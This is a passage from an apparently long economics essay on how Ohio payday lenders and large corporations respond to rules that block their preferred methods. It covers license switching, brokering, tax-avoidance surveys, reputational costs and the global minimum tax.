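The outcome depended largely on how the 2008 act defined a "short-term loan." The act barred anyone from making one without a license, but defined it as a loan made under the act. A lender that used another law was therefore not making a short-term loan, however short the loan was. The act also prohibited its licensees from using devices or subterfuge to avoid its requirements, but it had no licensees. The justices added that the legislature had not stopped the practice in more than five years. The Ohio House passed a bill in 2010 to ban the check-cashing fees and limit the other fees, but it never became law. Justice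 Pfeifer agreed with the ruling but asked whether the lobbyists had been smarter than the legislators.

Lenders then largely abandoned the route that the court had approved. Ohio also licensed credit services organizations, which arrange loans from other companies for a fee that the state did not cap. The Center for Responsible Lending (2015), which campaigns against payday lending, described Ohio payday lenders acting as brokers for lenders such as NCP Finance. By 2018 this model accounted for virtually all small, high-cost loans in the state, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

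Lenders that wanted only to stay open could have kept their existing licenses. The move to brokering suggests that lenders always preferred to earn more and weren't aiming for a particular income. It may also have raised some lenders' income above its level before the cap, since Ohio's payday loan prices were the highest in the nation, according to a 2016 Pew fact sheet that Schiff cites.

### The 2018 law

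In 2018 Ohio barred lenders licensed under the two older laws from making loans that were for $1,000 or less or lasted a year or less. Brokers could no longer arrange loans that were under $5,000, lasted a year or less, or had an APR above 28 percent. Lenders could not avoid these limits by switching to another of the old licenses, because the limits depended on the loan's size, length and price.

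The legislature also made the official license much more profitable. It kept the 28 percent limit on interest but let lenders add a monthly fee of up to $30 and, on loans of $500 or more, a 2 percent charge for making the loan. A customer who borrows $500 for 91 days and repays it all at the end can be charged $34.90 in interest, $90 for three monthly fees and $10 for making the loan. The total is $134.90, which is an APR of 108 percent.

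Companies did take out this license. The Ohio Division of Financial Institutions' *Annual Report* for 2022 lists 107 locations that made 278,424 loans, with an average APR of 110.68 percent after the regulator excluded one company's filing as not credible. The other figures are also uncertain because the regulator did not audit them. The report gives an average charge of $50.95 per loan, but dividing total charges by the number of loans gives $147, which is closer to what a three-month loan would cost.

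Pew had counted about 650 payday storefronts in 2016, so about five in six had closed or stopped making these loans. Small Loan Act locations had fallen to 35. Ohio closed the old routes and raised the permitted price in the same law, so it is impossible to say how many lenders would have stayed if the cap had remained at 28 percent.

Former payday lenders may have begun lending under Ohio's separate Consumer Installment Loan Act. Loans under the act, which generally must last at least six months, tripled in number from 2021 to 2022, while their average size fell from about $9,100 to $3,700. The regulator's data do not show whether former payday lenders made these loans.

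### Brokers, banks, tribes and wage advances

Texas lenders have long used brokers. The company that lends the money charges at most 10 percent a year, or 38 cents on $100 for two weeks, and the storefront collects the rest of what the borrower pays as a broker's fee. In 2004 a federal appeals court held in *Lovick v. Ritemoney* that such a fee was not interest under Texas law. This arrangement is still allowed, and the Texas Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner collects figures from each licensed location for its *Credit Access Business (CAB) Annual Data Report, CY 2024* (2025). Some Texas cities have restricted these loans, and the economists Wang and Burke found that the ordinances cut loan volume by 61 percent in Austin and 44 percent in Dallas. Volume fell when the cities began to enforce the ordinances, not when the ordinances took effect, and the remaining lenders did not change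 their prices.

Other payday lenders worked through banks. In 1978 the US Supreme Court decided that a national bank could charge customers in any state the interest rate that its home state allowed. Payday lenders in restrictive states then arranged loans on behalf of banks based in permissive states. *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) reports that federal regulators ended these arrangements for nationally chartered banks in 2001 and for state-chartered banks in 2005.

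Partnerships between banks and online lenders later revived the question of who the real lender is. A 2020 federal rule would have treated the bank as the lender if its name was on the loan agreement, but Congress repealed it in 2021. Ohio's regulator has since issued an alert on such partnerships. In its *Letter regarding Ohio Department of Financial Institutions recent bank partnership alert*, the American Fintech Council objects that the state had earlier read its Small Loan Act differently.

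Some online lenders claimed to belong to Native American tribes, which states generally cannot sue without their consent. In the best-known case, the businessman Scott Tucker ran a payday lending business through companies that tribes owned on paper. Prosecutors said the tribes received about 1 percent of the revenue, and in 2018 a federal judge sentenced Tucker to more than 16 years in prison. In 2019 a federal appeals court limited the protection that tribal ownership gives lenders, ruling in *Gingras v. Think Finance* that borrowers could seek an order to stop tribal officials from making illegal loans off the reservation.

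Wage advance companies argue that they do not lend. They pay workers part of the wages they have already earned, often for a small fee or an optional tip, and collect repayment on payday. A $3 fee on a $100 advance for one week would be an APR of 156 percent if the advance were a loan. Nevada and Missouri passed laws in 2023 that license these companies separately from lenders, while California began treating many of the advances as loans in 2025. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in 2024 to treat them as credit, then decided in December 2025 that some employer-linked advances are not credit. As with Ohio's older licenses, a company's costs depend on how officials classify it. But some of these companies never made payday loans, so their growth is not necessarily a response to rate caps.

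### States where lenders closed

Oregon's cap was looser than Ohio's 2008 cap, but most of Oregon's payday lenders still left. Starting in July 2007, Oregon limited charges to about $10 per $100 borrowed and required a term of at least 31 days. Ohio's 28 percent cap would have allowed only $2.38 on a 31-day loan of $100. Zinman reports that the number of licensed outlets in Oregon fell from 346 at the end of 2006 to 105 in February 2008 and 82 in September 2008, a drop of 76 percent.

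The Oregon cap covered all consumer loans under $50,000, so a lender gained nothing by taking out another license. The state also enforced the cap closely, examining licensees at least every two years.

Enforcement mattered in Arkansas too. In early 2008 the state's attorney general ordered 156 payday lenders to stop and sued some of them, and most were complying by June. Payday lenders in Arizona depended on an exemption from the state's general 36 percent cap until the exemption expired in 2010.

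In Illinois, by contrast, a 2005 reform regulated payday loans as a separate product, and many lenders began offering longer installment loans, which the state regulated much less. By January 2010 the state had 1,404 locations under its installment loan law and 438 under the payday law, though some of the installment lenders had presumably never made payday loans. Virginia restricted repeat borrowing from 2009, and the number of payday loans fell from 3.4 million to about 460,000 in a year. Some lenders there switched to open-ended credit lines or loans secured by cars.

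Lenders left states where the cap also covered loans in other legal categories and officials enforced it. Where another category had looser rules, they got a different license or changed the product. The strictness of the cap does not explain which lenders stayed. This evidence comes from only a few states, which also differed in their politics and in how much lenders could spend on lawyers. Oregon's lenders may also have had no profitable way to keep operating, so their closures do not show that they cared less about profit than Ohio's.

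### What borrowers did

Bhutta and colleagues compared households in Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire, which banned payday loans between 2009 and 2011, with households in states that did not change their laws. They used national surveys of about 45,000 households each, from January 2009 and June 2011. The bans lowered the share of households using payday loans by 2.8 percentage points, or 88 percent. Pawnshop use rose by 1.6 points, or 60 percent, and the share using any high-cost credit barely changed. People did not turn to credit cards. Without Arizona, the effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

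Borrowers may have replaced much less money than those shares suggest, because the average pawn loan was about $100 and the average payday loan was $375. If each household took one loan, the extra pawn loans would have replaced about 15 percent of the lost payday lending.

Zinman surveyed payday borrowers in Oregon and neighboring Washington, which had no cap, around the time Oregon's cap began and again five months later. The share using any expensive short-term credit fell by 7 to 9 percentage points in Oregon relative to Washington. Some borrowers overdrew their bank accounts or paid bills late instead, and their finances got worse on average. The survey is weak evidence. Only 6 percent of the customers in the sample completed the first round and only 400 people completed the second, and a foundation funded by payday lenders paid for the data, though it had no control over the paper.

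Melzer and Morgan (2012), in *Competition in a Consumer Loan Market*, found that where states prohibited payday loans, banks and credit unions reduced overdraft limits and fees and bounced checks they would otherwise have covered, rather than simply taking over the lost business. That fits the small rise in forced account closures that Bhutta and colleagues found after the bans. Dasgupta and Mason (2019), in *The Effect of Interest Rate Caps on Bankruptcy*, found that bans in four states had little effect on bankruptcies but increased late credit card payments and pawnshop use.

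| Question | Ohio after 2008 | Ohio after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rule block? | Two-week loans at about 391% under the check-cashing license | Small or short loans under the older laws or through brokers |
| What result was sought? | The income from small, short, high-priced loans | The same |
| What replaced the old route? | Two older lending laws, then brokering | For 107 locations in 2022, the official license; for the rest, unknown |
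| How fast? | Cashland before the act took effect; about 835 locations within a year | No clear rerouting by 2022 |
| How fully? | 57% on Cashland's $500 loan; up to 100% on others | An average APR of about 111% in 2022, within the law's limits |
| At what cost? | To lenders, fees and some closed stores; to borrowers, APRs of about 190–391% instead of 28% | To lenders, about five in six payday storefronts; to borrowers, fewer places to borrow but lower prices |

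## Why many firms avoid less tax than they could

Oregon's payday lenders closed when the state left them no looser license to switch to, but large American companies usually still have ways to cut their tax. Accountants, lawyers and bankers keep proposing new ones, and many companies turn them down.

Researchers call firms' tendency to avoid less tax than they could the undersheltering puzzle. A tax shelter is an arrangement whose main purpose is to lower tax. David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago who helped to identify the puzzle, has remarked that with so many shelters available, it is not clear "why any business pays tax at all". Chicago Booth's *Businesses, Want to Pay Less Tax?*, which quotes him, reports that Amazon, Netflix, General Motors and at least 57 other large companies paid no US income tax for 2018 on combined profits of $79 billion.

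A firm that wanted to lower its tax without limit would try to pay close to zero. Most large firms pay well above zero, so either they also want other things, or further avoidance would have larger downsides than outsiders can see.

### How much tax rates differ

One year's tax bill is a poor guide to how much tax a company avoids, because tax payments and the profits they relate to often fall in different years. Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2007), in *Long-Run Corporate Tax Avoidance*, therefore added up a company's cash tax payments over up to ten years and divided the total by its pretax earnings over the same period. A company that earns $100 million in each of two years and pays $10 million of tax in the first and $50 million in the second has yearly rates of 10 and 50 percent, but a two-year rate of 30 percent.

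More than a quarter of listed US firms kept their taxes below 20 percent of pretax earnings over such periods, when the federal rate was 35 percent, according to *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance* (Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock 2014). *The Asymmetric Tax Consequences of Foreign Tax Haven Use* reports that other firms paid the full rate or more.

A high tax rate does not prove that a firm is holding back, because the firm may have little to gain from avoidance. A grocery chain with all its stores in the United States has no foreign license income to book in Bermuda. Tax havens also have a drawback for firms that might lose money. If a subsidiary in a haven loses $50 million, the loss saves no tax there, but at home, at a 21 percent rate, it could have saved $10.5 million of tax on the company's other profits. The best place to look for restraint is therefore among firms that considered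 a particular scheme and rejected it.

### What tax executives say

Graham, Hanlon and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance*, surveyed US corporate tax executives in 2007 and analyzed the answers from 595 companies. Of the 509 that answered the relevant question, 395 had considered and rejected a strategy that an outside adviser had proposed. These companies then rated the reasons:

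| Reason for rejecting the strategy | Companies rating it important or very important |
|---|---|
| It lacked a business purpose or economic substance | 86.1% |
| It could harm the firm's reputation | 69.5% |
| The tax authority might detect and challenge it | 62.1% |
| It could attract bad press | 57.6% |
| The firm might later have to restate its accounts | 54.2% |
| It would lower pretax income in the accounts | 43.8% |
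| The accounts could not show the tax benefit | 39.2% |

The most common reason is largely legal. A US court can disallow a tax benefit if the transaction behind it did nothing except lower tax, even if the company followed the letter of the law. Congress has since written this rule into the tax code.

Legal risk and fees can be enough to make a company refuse a tax scheme. Suppose a scheme would save $10 million and the adviser charges $2 million. If the tax authority rejects it, the company must repay the $10 million plus a $2 million penalty. The expected gain in millions of dollars is 10 − 2 − 12p, where p is the chance of losing, so a company that cares only about money should refuse once p exceeds two-thirds. At even odds the scheme is still worth $2 million, and a company that refuses it must have some other reason, but outsiders seldom know what odds the company had in mind.

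The survey also let companies write in their own reasons. Of the 44 that did, 16 complained of fees, administration or staff costs. A shelter also takes money and attention from other projects. Research publicized by the University of Iowa found that firms with more profitable uses for their money invest less in shelters. So do firms with uncertain prospects, which might not have enough profit to benefit.

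Reputation mattered most to companies that outsiders watch. Among listed companies, 72 percent rated it important, compared with 59 percent of private ones, and larger firms and retailers were also more concerned about it. Some companies apply a "Wall Street Journal test", refusing any tax strategy that would look bad on the newspaper's front page. A General Electric representative once described its tax department's job in these terms, but the test evidently still allowed considerable tax avoidance, which the New York Times reported in 2011. GE's reported tax rate rose from 7.4 percent in its 2010 annual report to 21.6 percent in the next one.

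Executives may give whichever reason sounds best, so Graham and colleagues compared their answers with their companies' tax rates. Firms that rated reputation as important did pay somewhat higher rates over three years. But adding the rating to a statistical model raised the share of the variation in tax rates that the model explained only from 8.5 to 9.3 percent.

### Reported profit as the real target

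In the survey, 47 percent of listed companies said that top management cared more about the tax rate in the company's published accounts than about the cash it paid in tax, and only 15.5 percent said the reverse. Among private companies, which have no share price to worry about, 52 percent put cash first.

The best scheme can depend on which of the two measures management uses. A company that postpones $10 million of tax for five years can use the money in the meantime. But its accounts generally still show the $10 million as an expense now, so its reported profit hardly changes. A management that cares about reported profit may not bother with such a scheme, and an analyst who looks at cash taxes will mistake this different goal for restraint.

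Some companies have even paid extra tax to report higher earnings. Graham and colleagues cite a study of firms that fraudulently overstated their earnings and paid tax on the nonexistent profits to make them look real. The median payment was eight cents per dollar of overstated earnings.

### What happens to firms that get caught

If firms limit their tax avoidance to protect their reputations, public exposure should hurt the firms that don't. Gallemore and colleagues studied 118 firms that had come under public scrutiny for using tax shelters. They found little sign that the firms lost sales, had to advertise more, or lost their chief executives, finance chiefs or auditors. Share prices fell on the news but recovered within a few weeks. The firms did not reduce their tax avoidance afterward.

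An earlier study by Michelle Hanlon and Joel Slemrod found that share prices fell slightly after news that a firm had been involved in a tax shelter, and fell more for retailers. The falls could reflect expected back taxes and legal bills as well as lost goodwill, as Hanlon and Slemrod acknowledged. They also checked how investors reacted when a campaign group published the low tax rates of over 200 firms, and found no significant change in share prices.

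Graham and colleagues object that studies of exposed tax schemes include only firms that took the risk. Suppose an adviser offers 100 firms a scheme that saves $10 million and has a 30 percent chance of becoming public. For 40 of the firms, mostly retailers, exposure would cost $50 million in lost business, and for the other 60 it would cost nothing. The 40 refuse, because their expected loss of $15 million is more than the scheme saves. The 60 go ahead, and the press exposes about 18 of them. A researcher who studies those 18 will find no damage to reputation, although fear of it stopped 40 firms from using the scheme.

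Dhaliwal, Goodman and colleagues (2018), in *The Incidence, Valuation and Management of Tax-related Reputational Costs*, offer another reason why researchers find so little reputational damage from tax avoidance: the damage varies over time. They studied 2011, when Occupy Wall Street and other US protests drew attention to corporate taxes. In that year, and not in the two years before or after, firms with low tax rates for their industry had more negative news coverage than other firms. Their shares also did worse. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test for each year from 2002 to 2010 as if the protests had happened then. Their news score covers all news about a company, so it measures the reaction to low taxes only indirectly, but it is hard to see why other bad news would have been concentrated among low-tax firms in 2011 alone.

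### Campaigners and public tax reports

Activists have sometimes targeted particular firms. The charity ActionAid investigated which companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, had failed to publish full lists of their subsidiaries. It then asked Companies House, the British company registry, to enforce the rule requiring these lists (Tax Justice Network, *Public pressure works new report*, 2014). *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2014) found that after the campaign, the targeted firms' effective tax rates rose by about 2.7 percentage points relative to the rest of the index.

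Dhaliwal and colleagues point out two limits to this result. The gap opened because the other firms' taxes fell, not because the targeted firms reduced their tax avoidance. The effect was also significant only in politically sensitive industries, where firms may have worried more about officials than about customers.

In 2012, protesters picketed Starbucks's British shops over how little tax it paid in the country, and the company said it would voluntarily pay about $16 million more than the law required. It was evidently willing to pay something to protect its reputation. But a one-off payment did not require it to give up the arrangements that had kept its tax low.

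Governments have tried to make this kind of pressure routine by publicizing companies' taxes. Australia's tax office began publishing the income and tax of large companies in 2015. Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod (2018), in *Public Tax-Return Disclosure*, found a small rise in tax payments among the private companies on the list. Some private companies treated the list itself as an obstacle and acted to stay off it. Australia has since adopted country-by-country reporting for large multinationals.

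The European Union agreed in 2021 that multinationals with revenue above €750 million must publish their profits, taxes and staff numbers country by country. Most will first do so in 2026. *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (Soffe and Incerti, 2026) compares listed European firms above and below the threshold from 2019 to 2023. Tax authorities had received these figures privately since 2016, so any effect of the announcement should come from expected publicity rather than a greater risk of an audit.

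Soffe and Incerti found no overall rise in effective tax rates. But rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points at large energy, utility and real estate firms, mainly among those with ratings for their environmental and social conduct. Soffe and Incerti treat having such a rating as a sign that a firm cares about its image. They suggest that firms in these industries, which were getting more press attention, wanted a respectable rate on record before the first reports came out. Several European governments also imposed windfall taxes on energy companies from 2022, which could account for part of the rise in that industry.

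The first reports reveal less than campaigners hoped. Romania applied the rules before other countries, and Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta, in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*, collected reports from 144 multinationals. They estimate that the rules cover 569 non-EU groups, of which only 20 percent had published a report. Of all the reports, 38 percent were incomplete, and Apple, Nestlé and Procter & Gamble gave figures for Romania only. Companies may also combine most countries outside the EU into a single "Others" line, which held 71 percent of the profits. The Fair Tax Foundation looked at a wider set of 190 reports and judged 56 percent to be solid attempts at openness. A company that reports its profits under "Others" obeys the rules but keeps much of the protection of secrecy, so concern for its reputation gives it little reason to limit its tax avoidance.

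### Executives and their scruples

Some firms avoid less tax than they could partly because of who runs them. In *The Effects of Executives on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (2010), Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew tracked 908 executives as they moved between companies, to separate each person's effect on tax from the company's. Moving from the quarter of executives associated with the highest tax rates to the quarter associated with the lowest changed a company's reported rate by about 11 percent. However, a board that wants lower taxes can hire an executive known for delivering them.

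Boards may also discourage tax avoidance. The American Accounting Association (2017) reported research by James Chyz and Fabio Gaertner finding that a very low tax rate came to predict a chief executive's departure after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened US corporate accounting rules. Chyz and Gaertner interpret this as boards reacting to the greater political and reputational harm from avoidance.

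In *Corporate Tax Avoidance and High Powered Incentives*, Desai and Dharmapala (2004) found that when firms tied more of their executives' pay to the share price, they tended to shelter less income from tax rather than more, though the relationship depended on how the firm was governed. They argue that the complicated structures that reduce tax also make it easier for managers to take money from shareholders. Managers who own more of the company gain less from taking its money, so they have less use for the structures. On this account, some of the sheltering at firms with less incentive pay benefited the managers, and a firm that shelters little may be serving its owners well.

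There is very little direct evidence of moral restraint. The survey by Graham and colleagues did not include a moral reason among its choices, and only two companies wrote in that they wanted to be good corporate citizens. These responses probably understate moral restraint. Partnoy observed that some people refuse to work on deals they find distasteful, and an executive who felt this way might well tell colleagues that the deal would look bad, which the survey would have recorded as concern for reputation.

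### A weaker goal or a broader one

A firm that avoids little tax may not care much about tax, or it may care a great deal but also care about its reputation. A simple model shows why its usual behavior is not enough to tell which is true.

Suppose a company chooses how much income, A, to shelter at a tax rate of t. Each sheltered dollar costs it r in reputation, and sheltering also costs kA²/2 in fees and effort, so every extra dollar is harder to shelter than the last. Let w be the value the company puts on a dollar of tax saved, where 1 means that it is as good as any other dollar. The company does best by sheltering

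A = (wt − r) / k.

Two companies face a tax rate of 25 percent and k = 0.0025, with A in millions of dollars. The first has w = 1 and loses 10 cents of reputation per dollar sheltered (r = 0.10). The second has no reputation to lose (r = 0) but values a dollar of tax saved at only 60 cents (w = 0.6). Both shelter $60 million. If the public stops paying attention, the first company's r falls to zero and it raises its sheltering to $100 million, while the second stays at $60 million.

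Different changes would pick out other explanations:

| What holds the firm back | Public attention fades | A court approves the scheme | Advisers cut their fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | It avoids more | Little change | Little change |
| Legal risk | No change | It adopts the scheme | Little change |
| Cost | No change | Little change | It adopts the scheme |
| An executive's scruples | No change | No change | No change |

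In practice the causes overlap. For example, a court's approval would also make a scheme less embarrassing. A firm held back by two causes might not respond if only one is removed.

European banks provide the closest thing to a test of what happens when attention fades. An earlier law required them to publish country-by-country figures from 2015, and campaigners used the data to rank them. According to the research that Soffe and Incerti summarize, the banks' effective tax rates then rose by about 3.6 percentage points. The 2021 rules exempted banks because they already reported, and campaigners turned to the industries that were about to start. Banks still had to publish their figures, but fewer people read them. Transparency International's site for tracking the taxes of Europe's largest banks now links to a gaming platform. After 2021, effective tax rates at large banks fell by more than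 7 percentage points relative to smaller banks.

The drop was smaller at consumer banks and the very largest banks, which the public would be more likely to notice, as one would expect if reputation had been holding them back. But interest rates and many banks' profits rose sharply in 2022. If tax payments lagged behind profits, the ratio of tax to profit would have fallen temporarily even with no change in avoidance. The comparison with smaller banks removes this effect only if the smaller banks' profits rose by as much.

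Dhaliwal and colleagues found that the US firms with the worst press coverage in 2011 had higher tax rates in the years after the Occupy Wall Street protests, even though the press had lost interest in the movement by the spring of 2012. Perhaps these firms expected the attention to return, or perhaps rebuilding a tax structure takes more than two years.

Another way to separate the explanations is to compare a firm's visible tax avoidance with its hidden avoidance. A firm with a weak interest in tax should avoid little of it by any method, whereas one protecting its reputation has reason to give up only the methods people can see. Austin and Wilson (2017), in *An Examination of Reputational Costs and Tax Avoidance*, found that firms with valuable consumer brands avoid less tax. According to Graham and colleagues, an earlier draft found that such firms reported higher tax rates in their accounts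 but did not pay more in cash. The result therefore seems to depend on how avoidance is measured, and the draft's finding looks more like concern for appearances.

Leaks of confidential files from offshore law firms and banks provide a sharper comparison, because the companies named in them did not choose the timing. Bilicka and Traini (2026), in *A Leak in Paradise*, found that after such leaks firms reduced their presence in tax havens, appointed more directors and paid higher dividends, but their effective tax rates did not rise. This may be because some of the haven subsidiaries never saved much tax. Bilicka and Traini suggest that shareholders worried that managers were using these subsidiaries to divert money. If so, closing them would reassure investors without raising the firm's taxes. Or the firms may have found less conspicuous ways to keep their taxes from rising.

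## Rules that block the result, and firms' efforts to change them

Ohio's payday lenders and the makers of roll-your-own tobacco could switch to another method because the rules blocked one and left others open. The same was true of the hypothetical company that lost its interest deduction and sold its brand name to a subsidiary instead. If the government had required that company to pay at least $25 million in tax on its $100 million of income, however it arranged its affairs, selling the brand would have saved nothing, because the company would have had to pay the shortfall.

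A rule that fixes the outcome is a harder test of whether firms pursue goals. A firm that wants low taxes can comply, escape the rule or try to change it. Compliance is weak evidence either way, since a firm indifferent to tax would also comply. Trying to escape or change the rule is stronger evidence of a goal, because an indifferent firm would not spend money on either.

Few real rules fully determine an outcome. Ohio's 2018 law came close by restricting the size, length and price of small loans, so lenders no longer gained by switching licenses. Governments have tried several ways to do the same with corporate tax, and each leaves some gap.

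### The global minimum tax

In 2021 nearly 140 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent tax in every country where they operate. The rules, known as Pillar Two, cover groups with annual revenue above €750 million and first took effect in 2024. A group that earns $100 million in a country and pays $5 million of tax there is $10 million short of 15 percent.

1. Its effective rate in that country is 5 percent, which is 10 points short of the minimum.
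2. The group subtracts an allowance for real activity from its profit. The allowance will eventually be 5 percent of payroll and 5 percent of buildings and equipment, and is higher until 2033. With $20 million of payroll and $40 million of equipment, it is $3 million, which leaves $97 million.
3. The top-up tax is 10 percent of $97 million, or $9.7 million, and the group pays $14.7 million in all.

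*Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains who collects the top-up. The country where the group earned the profit can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can charge the parent. If neither acts, other countries where the group operates can collect the money under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule. A tax haven that declines to charge the top-up therefore gives up revenue that another country can collect. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax, including most of those with low or no corporate tax.

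With the same staff and equipment in each place, the group's tax on the $100 million is:

| Local tax rate | Tax without the minimum | Tax with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $14.55 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $14.70 million |
| 12.5% | $12.5 million | $14.93 million |
| 25% | $25 million | $25 million |

Moving the profit from the 12.5 percent country to the one with no tax used to save $12.5 million and now saves less than $0.4 million. Moving it out of the 25 percent country still saves over $10 million. The minimum tax removes most of the incentive to choose one haven over another, but only part of the incentive to use a haven.

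The group can still reduce its top-up tax by moving real activity to the country with no tax. If it had $1 billion of payroll and equipment there, its allowance would be $50 million and its top-up tax $7.5 million.

### The US tax on reported profit

Since 2023 the United States has had a corporate alternative minimum tax for companies whose profits average more than $1 billion a year over three years. The minimum is 15 percent of book income, the profit a company reports to its shareholders, after some adjustments. A company that reports $2 billion to shareholders but has only $800 million of taxable income after deductions would owe $168 million in ordinary tax at 21 percent. The minimum would be $300 million, so the company would pay an extra $132 million, which it could use as a credit in later years when its ordinary tax exceeds the minimum.

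The company can't avoid the minimum tax by finding another deduction, because most deductions don't reduce it. It could report less profit, but that would displease shareholders. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, far more listed companies gave priority to the tax rate in their accounts than to the cash tax they paid, so for many firms the minimum tax creates a conflict between paying less tax and reporting more profit.

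The tax has gaps, however. Companies can deduct the cost of equipment as quickly as they can under the ordinary tax, and business credits, such as the research credit, can offset up to about three-quarters of what they owe.

Congress had tried a similar tax on book income from 1987 to 1989. Several studies found that affected firms reported less profit in 1987. Choi, Gramlich and Thomas (2001), in *Potential Errors in Detecting Earnings Management*, argued that flaws in the tests could have produced that result.

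### Rules against steps taken only for tax

General anti-avoidance rules disregard steps taken only to lower tax. The American version goes back to the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell some shares that her company owned. If the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she set up a new company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it after six days and took the shares, claiming a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate. The court accepted that the steps matched the words of the statute but still taxed her on a dividend, because the new company had no business to carry out.

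The 2010 law that put this doctrine, called economic substance, into the tax code requires that a transaction change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from tax, and that the taxpayer have a substantial purpose other than tax. The penalty for failing this test is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. If a scheme costs $2 million and would save $10 million in tax, a company should refuse it when the chance of losing is above 67 percent under the lower penalty, or above 57 percent under the higher one.

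These rules cover relabeling methods that no legislator thought of, but they do little about real changes in a firm's operations. A company that moves its laboratory to Ireland has changed its economic position, even if it did so to save tax.

### Early evidence on the minimum tax

Evidence on the minimum tax is recent because the first payments came long after the profits were earned. Groups with a calendar accounting year had to file their Irish returns for 2024 and pay by June 30, 2026, according to the Irish tax authority, Revenue (2026). Ireland then collected €1.3 billion of corporation tax in July, about €1 billion of it top-up tax, according to The Currency's *The first €1bn in 15% tax from multinationals has landed*. KPMG's *Exchequer returns May 2026* (2026) mentions a government projection of an additional €3 billion. The Netherlands collected €449 million in 2026, according to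 a Bloomberg figure in UA.News' *European Commission explores directing minimum tax revenue to EU budget*.

The OECD estimates that the global minimum tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion worldwide in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of all corporate tax receipts, according to a news report carried by WDEZ. Its working paper *MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose at the groups above the threshold, with little sign of an effect on their investment or employment.

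The rise in rates suggests that groups did not fully escape the tax in its first year. But Taxand, a network of tax advisers, points out that the paper uses the tax rate in each group's consolidated accounts, which differs from the country-by-country rate in the rules. The paper also can't separate the effects of the three top-up taxes. Groups with revenue near €750 million are small compared with Apple or Pfizer, and may have had less profit in havens before the tax began.

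Nobody has yet measured how much profit the global minimum tax brought back from havens. The OECD's (2026) estimates of its effect on profit shifting come from a model. Boukal, Janský and Palanský (2025), in *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting*, made a similar forecast using tax returns and other records of all multinationals active in Slovakia. They expect Slovak corporate tax revenue to rise by 4 percent, with half of the increase coming from top-up taxes and half from profits that companies no longer shift abroad. They expect the tax to target 49 percent of previously shifted profits.

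### Governments that give the tax back

Governments can still compete for multinationals under the minimum tax, because the rules treat different kinds of help differently. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country and pays 15 percent, and the government wants to give it $10 million. With an ordinary tax credit, the group's tax falls to $5 million and its effective rate to 5 percent, so it owes a $10 million top-up and gains nothing. (The example ignores the allowance for real activity.)

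A refundable credit, which the government pays in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it, counts as income instead of a reduction in tax. The effective rate is then 15/110, or 13.6 percent, and the top-up is $1.5 million. After the credit, the group pays a net $6.5 million. If it used to pay $5 million with an ordinary credit, switching to a refundable one gives a recovery share of (15 − 6.5) / (15 − 5), or 85 percent.

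Ireland raised its refundable research credit from 25 to 30 percent in 2024, the year it adopted the Pillar Two minimum tax, and to 35 percent for 2026. Singapore announced a credit in 2024 that covers up to half the cost of some investments and pays out any unused amount within four years. Under Pillar Two, a credit counts as income only if it is paid within four years, so Singapore probably designed its credit with that rule in mind.

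In January 2026, 147 countries agreed to loosen the global minimum tax's limits on tax credits. According to Bruegel, firms can now use ordinary credits tied to real activity without triggering the top-up tax, up to 5.5 percent of payroll or depreciation, or 1 percent of tangible assets. A factory with a $100 million payroll could receive $5.5 million this way. The change largely benefits the United States, which relies on ordinary credits, while European countries already used subsidies and refundable credits. Bruegel's *How global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe's tax incentives* estimates how much each EU country could offer under the new limits, but cautions that these estimates are not predictions of what governments or firms will do.

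Some governments have designed taxes that apply only to groups that would otherwise owe the top-up elsewhere. In September 2026 the countries behind Pillar Two decided that such taxes generally won't count toward the 15 percent minimum, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026). They also promised further guidance on discriminatory taxes and related benefits, so Kane's cycle has begun here with governments, rather than firms, avoiding the rule.

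An analyst should not attribute a recovery to a company when the government only changed the form of its tax credit. The company's own part is deciding where to put staff and equipment and which incentives to claim. GGI, a network of advisers, tells companies in *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) to focus on the location, character and timing of their taxes and on getting the most from incentives and real activity. The article is marketing, but it shows what advisers are selling now.

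### The exemption for American groups

President Trump rejected the deal on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax, Section 899, on US income going to countries that applied the backstop rule to American companies. According to Bruegel, the threat ended only after France and Germany accepted American demands in June 2025. The Hill's *G7 agrees to exclude US from corporate minimum tax* (2025) reports that the G7 governments issued a nonbinding statement in favor of excluding US companies. The January 2026 agreement put the exclusion into the rules.

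Under this "side-by-side" system, other countries stop charging the parent-level and backstop top-up taxes to groups with an American parent, but those groups still owe domestic top-up taxes. The United States was the only country whose tax system qualified as of January 2026, according to EY (2026), and American groups got no relief for 2024 and 2025.

The exemption matters because the US minimum tax on foreign profit still averages a company's taxes across all foreign countries. Many writers call it a 14 percent tax, because a company that pays 14 percent abroad owes nothing more. At the 2026 rates, an American group that earns $100 in a haven with no tax and $100 in a country that taxes it at 30 percent owes nothing extra, since its $27 credit for foreign tax exceeds the $25.20 minimum. A German group with the same profits would owe a $15 top-up on the haven profit, before the allowance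 for real activity. If the haven has a domestic top-up tax, both groups pay it and the American group loses its advantage.

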